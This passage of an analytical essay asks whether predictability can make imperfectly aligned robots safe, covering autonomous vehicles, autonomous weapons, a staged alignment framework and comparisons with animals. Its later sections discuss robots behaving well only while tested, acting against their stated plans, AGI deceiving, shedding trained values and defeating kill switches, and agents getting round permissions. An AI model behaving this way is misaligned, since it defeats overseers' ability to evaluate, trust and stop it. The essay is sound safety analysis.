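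Waymo responds to such criticism with its overall safety record, and Potter cites its claim of 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That figure is compatible with the ban, because an average over millions of ordinary miles is weak evidence of what happens in coned-off lanes, just as 3,000 trials are weak evidence of what happens in the 30 with white linen. The insurance institute's comparison of crash rates, one of the more careful ones, left out freeways.

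To return to the freeways, Waymo has to show the DMV that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. If its cars passed 3,000 varied closures without entering any, Waymo could claim a failure rate below about one in 1,000. But if its fleet met 5,000 closures a week, that rate could still mean up to about five entries a week.

### Weapons that nobody can predict

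The European Union's Machinery Regulation excludes machines designed specially for military or police purposes. Governments are still arguing about whether to have any binding rules for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention.

In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed making predictability a condition of legality for autonomous weapons. It called for a ban on those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, mainly because such weapons would strike indiscriminately. It also called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. For all others, it proposed human supervision and limits on the types of target, the area, duration and scale of their use, and their use where civilians are present.

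These limits resemble the operating conditions of a delivery robot, but different people have to make the predictions. The Red Cross is concerned with commanders and operators, who can obey the laws of war only if they can foresee what a weapon will hit. Armies do not want their weapons to be predictable to the enemy. Civilians nearby need to know what the weapon will mistake for a target, but they are the least likely to find out. Testing is also harder than on a road, because an opponent will look for conditions the testers left out.

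On 21 November 2026, a UN conference in Geneva agreed to begin drafting an international instrument on autonomous weapons over the next two years. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that 128 states took part. According to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. The agreement does not settle whether the instrument will be legally binding, so for now no treaty specifically prohibits an autonomous weapon for being unpredictable.

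## Can predictability make a non-aligned machine safe enough?

The Red Cross treats predictability as necessary for a lawful autonomous weapon but not as enough, since it would also ban predictable weapons that target people. For robots that work among the public, van Lier and colleagues give predictability a larger role. In October 2026 they argued, in outline:

1. Nobody can make a robot's values match people's completely, so robots will sometimes do things that people object to.
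2. The sensible question is therefore when this remaining misalignment is acceptable.
3. People live and work with animals, which neither understand nor share human values, because they can anticipate roughly what an animal might do.
4. Designers can make robots possible to anticipate in a similar way.
5. People can then adjust their own behaviour and the robot's surroundings until the remaining risk is acceptable.

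The case for the first premise rests on problems with two ways of giving a robot human values. One is to build a moral agent, a machine that tells right from wrong and chooses accordingly. That might require something like consciousness, which nobody knows how to build, and a machine that chose its own values might choose different ones from ours. The other is for designers to supply the values, but then someone needs the authority to pick them. A short list of values leaves much to interpretation, and a long one contains conflicts. Values also change, and their exceptions and background assumptions are hard to encode. At the hospital, nurses and porters may disagree about whether urgent medicines should go through a doorway before a patient in a wheelchair, and their views may change by next year.

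These obstacles make complete alignment implausible, but they are a weaker reason to stop trying to maximise alignment. Van Lier and colleagues correctly point out that even a closely aligned robot might learn something unacceptable. However, nobody can make a robot completely predictable either, and that is no reason to stop making robots more predictable.

### Three conditions and four stages

Van Lier and colleagues compare the problem to building a playground. Children will fall, so the builders keep the climbing frames low and the ground soft. The remaining risk is acceptable if it is limited, justified and open to revision.

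Whether a risk is limited depends on how likely and severe the harm is, whether it is reversible, how many people are exposed and how vulnerable they are, what resources the robot can use, and whether small risks add up. By these criteria, the risk might be limited for a delivery robot that blocks a doorway twice a day but not for one that knocks over a frail patient once a year.

A limited risk can still be unfair, so justifying it requires showing who bears it, who had the power to accept it, and who can get protection or compensation. Hospital staff, for example, may put up with a robot only because they had no say in the decision to use it. The judgement must also stay open to revision, because conditions change. As summers have got hotter, children have burned themselves on playground equipment that used to be safe.

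People can't limit or justify a risk they haven't identified, and they can identify the risks of an autonomous robot only if they have some idea of what it might do. Predictability therefore matters even though it isn't one of the three conditions.

The framework introduces a robot in four stages:

| Stage | Setting | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| System alignment | Development | Make the robot robust, match what it looks able to do to what it can do, and disclose what they still don't know |
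| Context alignment | A proposed place and job | List what could go wrong there, then approve the robot, refuse it or set conditions |
| Normative alignment | An organisation, such as a hospital | Phase out unwanted learned behaviour and agree on the limits of what the robot may learn |
| Individual alignment | A private home | Let the robot learn one user's wishes within those limits |

In the context stage, a group of experts may decide to reshape the surroundings to suit the robot, for example by widening a doorway. Van Lier and colleagues call this envelopment and would allow it only where the robot is the best option for a job worth doing. Otherwise, the robot should go back to its developers. For robots in the home, they suggest rules like those for pets, with licences for some robots, insurance, and a team that can disable and remove dangerous ones.

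The order of the stages follows a proposal by the philosopher Ibo van de Poel to treat the introduction of a disruptive technology as a social experiment. The experiment proceeds in small, documented steps and can stop at any of them. The framework is still only a proposal, and Van Lier and colleagues leave open who would oversee the stages and which laws would enforce them.

### From animals to robots

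The comparison with animals comes from *The New Breed* (Darling, 2022; first published in 2021). Darling, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants people to stop comparing robots with humans because she thinks this comparison exaggerates fears about jobs and confuses questions of responsibility. Like robots, animals sense, decide, act and learn, and people have used them for tasks that humans do badly. Pigeons carried messages, and dolphins found underwater mines. Darling also recognizes differences between robots and animals. Animals can feel, whereas in her view a robot suffers no more than a kitchen blender does, and animals cope better with the unexpected.

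Van Lier and colleagues say that animals act unpredictably in a predictable manner. An animal's body limits what it can do, its history and training suggest what it will do, and its surroundings offer it only certain opportunities. A porter who meets a guide dog in the corridor may not know whether it will sniff the linen, but can be sure that it won't push the trolley into the lift. People can use the same three guides to anticipate what the delivery robot will do.

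*Bounded Alignment* (Minai, 2025) also starts from animals but draws a different lesson for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that can act competently in almost any situation. An agent has bounded alignment if its behaviour is almost always acceptable, though not necessarily ideal, to almost everyone it deals with or affects. Minai thinks people should expect no more of AGI than of well-behaved humans and trained animals. A robot attendant in a nursing home would need autonomy, imagination and creativity to be useful, but those qualities would also enable it to deceive and disobey.

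"Almost always" does not specify how harmful the exceptions are. A robot might behave acceptably in 99.9 per cent of its encounters with people, and in the rest it might block a door or break someone's hip. The condition that risk be limited distinguishes between these two outcomes, but Minai's definition does not.

But Minai gives more weight to the possibility that machines will be harder to read than animals. When someone swats at a bee and it stings, they understand why, because people also fight back. An AGI agent might have no kin, might not age, and could copy or modify its own mind. Minai therefore wants developers to make such agents more like living things and to teach them values from the start, in stages, as parents teach children. Minai also asks whether developers could keep to a limited number of well-understood types, comparable to species. That would help the porter, whose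 knowledge of one robot would carry over to others of its type.

### How well do people anticipate dogs?

People have lived with dogs for thousands of years, so dogs are a favorable case for the claim that people can stay safe around animals by anticipating what they will do. *The abilities in dog pain sign recognition* reports that American emergency departments treated about 350,000 dog bites in 2018, or roughly one for every 930 people. Of 484 self-identified bite victims in Britain, 320 were bitten by a dog they knew. This shows that familiarity doesn't reliably protect people, though it doesn't show that familiar dogs are more dangerous, because people spend much more time near dogs they know.

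People also misread dogs. *Teaching Children and Parents to Understand Dog Signaling* reports that children and adults often miss signs of stress, and that owning a dog does not predict how well someone understands dogs. The evidence on whether experience helps is mixed. In *Matters of development and experience*, people without experience of dogs rated aggressive dogs more positively than people with experience did, but the paper also cites studies in which experience made no difference or inexperienced adults did better.

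*How Parents Perceive the Potential Risk of a Child-Dog Interaction* offers a more specific explanation. Adults easily recognise a dog's threats but find it much harder to recognise the signals it uses to avoid conflict. They may therefore miss the warnings that come while there is still plenty of time to back away.

Dogs and people nevertheless get along fairly well, but anticipation is only part of the reason. Owners use leads and fences, and authorities can have a dangerous dog put down. Breeders have also spent many generations selecting animals that people can tolerate, which is a crude form of alignment. People let dogs into their homes and keep tigers behind bars for reasons other than how predictable the animals are. The history of domestic animals therefore supports combining anticipation with containment and selection. Van Lier and colleagues include containment in their framework,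 so this history counts more against the claim that people need only predictability than against their proposal.

Thinking of robots as animals may also have drawbacks. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) recommends that soldiers treat AI systems somewhat as handlers treat dogs, but warns that soldiers can become attached to them. It cites a report of a soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a damaged robot.

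### Harm that people can see coming

A robot that rams every trolley is easy to predict but still dangerous to anyone who can't get out of its way. Van Lier and colleagues can reply that such a robot would fail their first condition, because nobody has limited the harm. That is a good reply, but it means that most of the safety may come from the limits on harm rather than from predictability.

Suppose a robot meets *n* people a day and in a fraction *f* of those meetings reverses without checking behind it. If a fraction *a* of people anticipate this and step aside, and the rest get hurt, then

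$$\text{injuries per day} = n f (1 - a)$$

If people and machines meet 200 times a day, a machine reverses carelessly in one meeting in 1,000, and 90 per cent of people anticipate it, someone gets hurt every 50 days on average. Raising that 90 per cent to 99 would make it every 500 days. A rear sensor that prevented nine in ten of the careless reversals would have the same effect without people having to learn anything.

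Predictability can also make the maker more responsible for harm. The legal scholar Ignacio Cofone would make Microsoft's liability for its chatbot Tay depend on how far the company could have foreseen the chatbot's behaviour, according to The Regulatory Review's *Robots Are People Too…Maybe* (2019). By that standard, a hospital supplier that knows its robots reverse into people has a weaker defence than one whose robot did something nobody could have expected.

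The animal comparison leads to a similar duty for owners. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Are robots like animals?* (2019) quotes a 2009 proposal by Schaerer and colleagues to hold the owner of a semi-autonomous machine liable for supervising it negligently, as the law does with owners of domesticated animals. The philosophers Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio think the comparison is unnecessary because courts can treat robots as somewhat unpredictable manufactured products. On either view, harm is not excused just because the victim could see it coming.

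### Machines change faster than animals

Although a dog learns new habits, it doesn't gain new abilities overnight, as a robot can through an update. A robot that keeps learning can also gradually stop matching what people know about it. Minai warns that AGI agents could lose whatever "factory settings" for good behaviour they start with, because later learning might dilute these settings or the agents might deliberately discard them.

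Dogs and military AI also fail for different reasons. Wood notes that a dog may err out of fear or frenzy, whereas a military AI may err because of a programming mistake, electronic interference or training data corrupted by an enemy. A handler can often see that a dog is afraid, but corrupted data may produce no visible sign. A mistake in one networked system can also spread to many others, which a dog's mistake usually does not do.

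The best answer is that people can control machines in ways they can't, or won't, control animals. Philosophical Disquisitions describes how the neuroscientist José Delgado implanted electrodes in a bull's brain and used a radio controller to stop it as it charged him. Nobody requires dog owners to do this, probably because it would be cruel. Fitting a delivery robot with a remote stop button isn't cruel, at least if robots can't suffer. Its makers can also cap its speed, build it without a gripper or stop it from learning. If they find a fault, they can correct every robot in the fleet at once.

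Preventing a robot from learning makes it easier to anticipate but may make it useless in places its designers didn't foresee. As a compromise, the framework lets the robot learn only within limits set during the normative stage. This would preserve the comparison with animals if engineers could enforce the limits, but nobody has yet shown how to write limits that cover everything a robot might learn if it invents its own sub-goals.

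### Good behaviour during the trial

Introducing a robot in stages works only if its behaviour in one stage is evidence of how it will behave in the next. A strategic robot could pass every stage by behaving well because it is being tested. For example, it could behave well in a hospital, where many people supervise it, and differently in a home with one elderly resident.

Van Lier and colleagues mostly set aside the possibility that a robot could choose its own objectives or override the ones it has been given, calling it remote in a footnote. That may be reasonable for a delivery robot. Minai, writing about much more capable agents, regards the ability to deceive as inseparable from general intelligence.

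A robot can also mislead people without having a strategy to deceive them. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* describes robots that produce a sensible-sounding plan and then act against it, and others that do the right thing for the wrong internal reasons. A supervisor who approved the robot's written plans during the hospital trial would therefore have learned less about the robot than it seemed.

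A defender of the framework can point to limits that hold whatever the robot is trying to do. If it can't exceed walking pace and a nurse can switch it off, people need not know whether it behaves well because it shares their goals. Van Lier and colleagues require that human intervention remain effective and that people can shut the robot down or return it to a safe state. Minai thinks that kill switches would be futile against AGI agents. If so, this defence works for hospital carts but not for AGI agents, the machines people would most need protection from.

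### Who has to adapt?

In the reversing example, 90 per cent of people anticipated the robot, but that average does not show how injuries are distributed. Suppose 160 of the robot's 200 daily meetings are with staff, 97.5 per cent of whom anticipate it, and 40 are with visitors, 60 per cent of whom do. On average, 4 staff and 16 visitors fail to anticipate it each day, so visitors suffer four-fifths of the injuries although they account for only a fifth of the meetings.

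Dog bites show a similar pattern. *Can Children of Different Ages Recognize Dog Communication Signals in Different Situations?* reports that children under ten are the most common victims of dog attacks in the United States. A small child may mistake bared teeth for a smile, and children aged three to five interpreted most stress signals as playfulness or affection. Children's size and behaviour probably also contribute to the attacks, but a safety scheme that relies on anticipation protects children who misread these signals least.

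Most bystanders also did not agree to adapt. *The New Breed*, a review that shares its title with Darling's book, describes Marty, a robot with googly eyes that patrols a grocery store for spills and loudly calls employees to clean them up. The employees dislike it, and it annoys many customers. They can learn its habits, but only because the shop has imposed that task on them. Soldiers in Wood's scheme are better placed than hospital visitors, who can't test a robot before they meet it in a corridor. The soldiers would take part in an AI system's training and deliberately try to trick or break it.

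The condition that a risk be justified directly addresses this objection, since justifying a risk means considering who bears it and who had the power to accept it. Van Lier and colleagues also warn that reshaping a workplace around a robot may create extra labour, restrict workers or make the building less accessible. The weakness is that their context stage gives the decision to a group of experts and "other stakeholders", which a hospital could easily fill with managers and engineers. A fairer rule would require the robot to be safe around people who have never seen it, and treat the porter's skill at anticipating it as a bonus.

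### Values as a basis for prediction

Experience best helps people predict a machine in situations they have already seen it handle. Suppose two delivery robots have each given way to 1,000 trolleys. One does so because its software heavily penalises coming close to a person, and the other because it has a rule about trolleys. Now a patient falls to the floor in front of one of the robots, with no trolley nearby. A porter who knows only the robots' records can't tell which one this is, but a porter who knows that its software penalises coming close to a person can predict that it will stop, as long as it detects the patient.

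This is a reason to pursue alignment as well as predictability. A shared goal would help people predict a machine in situations that no rule covers, as it does with a colleague. A machine whose values were known but hostile would also be easier to predict, but that would only warn people of the harm it might do. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) draws a connection in the other direction: when people can't anticipate how an agent will solve a problem, they also can't tell which human values its solution will affect or how serious the misalignment is.

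Van Lier and colleagues could answer that people can only infer a robot's values from its behaviour, and the two robots behaved identically 1,000 times. Minai adds that researchers who probe language models for hidden values are likely to miss the ones they didn't think to look for. Even a robot with good values may be clumsy or fail to see the patient.

Knowing a machine's values is useful in situations where people have no experience of the machine, but that knowledge is also uncertain there, so people still need limits in case they have the values wrong. Under the framework, people don't have to choose between relying on values and setting limits. Its normative stage is meant to align what the robot learns with the values of the people around it, and each stage aligns the robot as far as is reasonable for that stage.

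### Systems without a body

Van Lier and colleagues developed the framework for embodied robots and leave open what would have to change for systems based on language models. They define embodiment broadly enough to include an interface, and they give a chatbot asked for medical advice as one example of a system in the wrong role. But much of the comparison with animals depends on the body. A guide dog's body prevents it from doing many things, whereas a text box puts almost no limits on what a chatbot might say. A chatbot's past behavior is also a poor guide to what it will do once its maker replaces the model.

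The remaining option is to control the machine's surroundings. A hospital can decide which questions a chatbot may answer, and which files and programs an agent may use. An agent with no access to patients' records can't delete them, however strange its reasoning, provided the restriction holds. These permissions would have to limit software as wheels and motors limit the delivery robot, and the hospital would have to test whether the agent can get around them.
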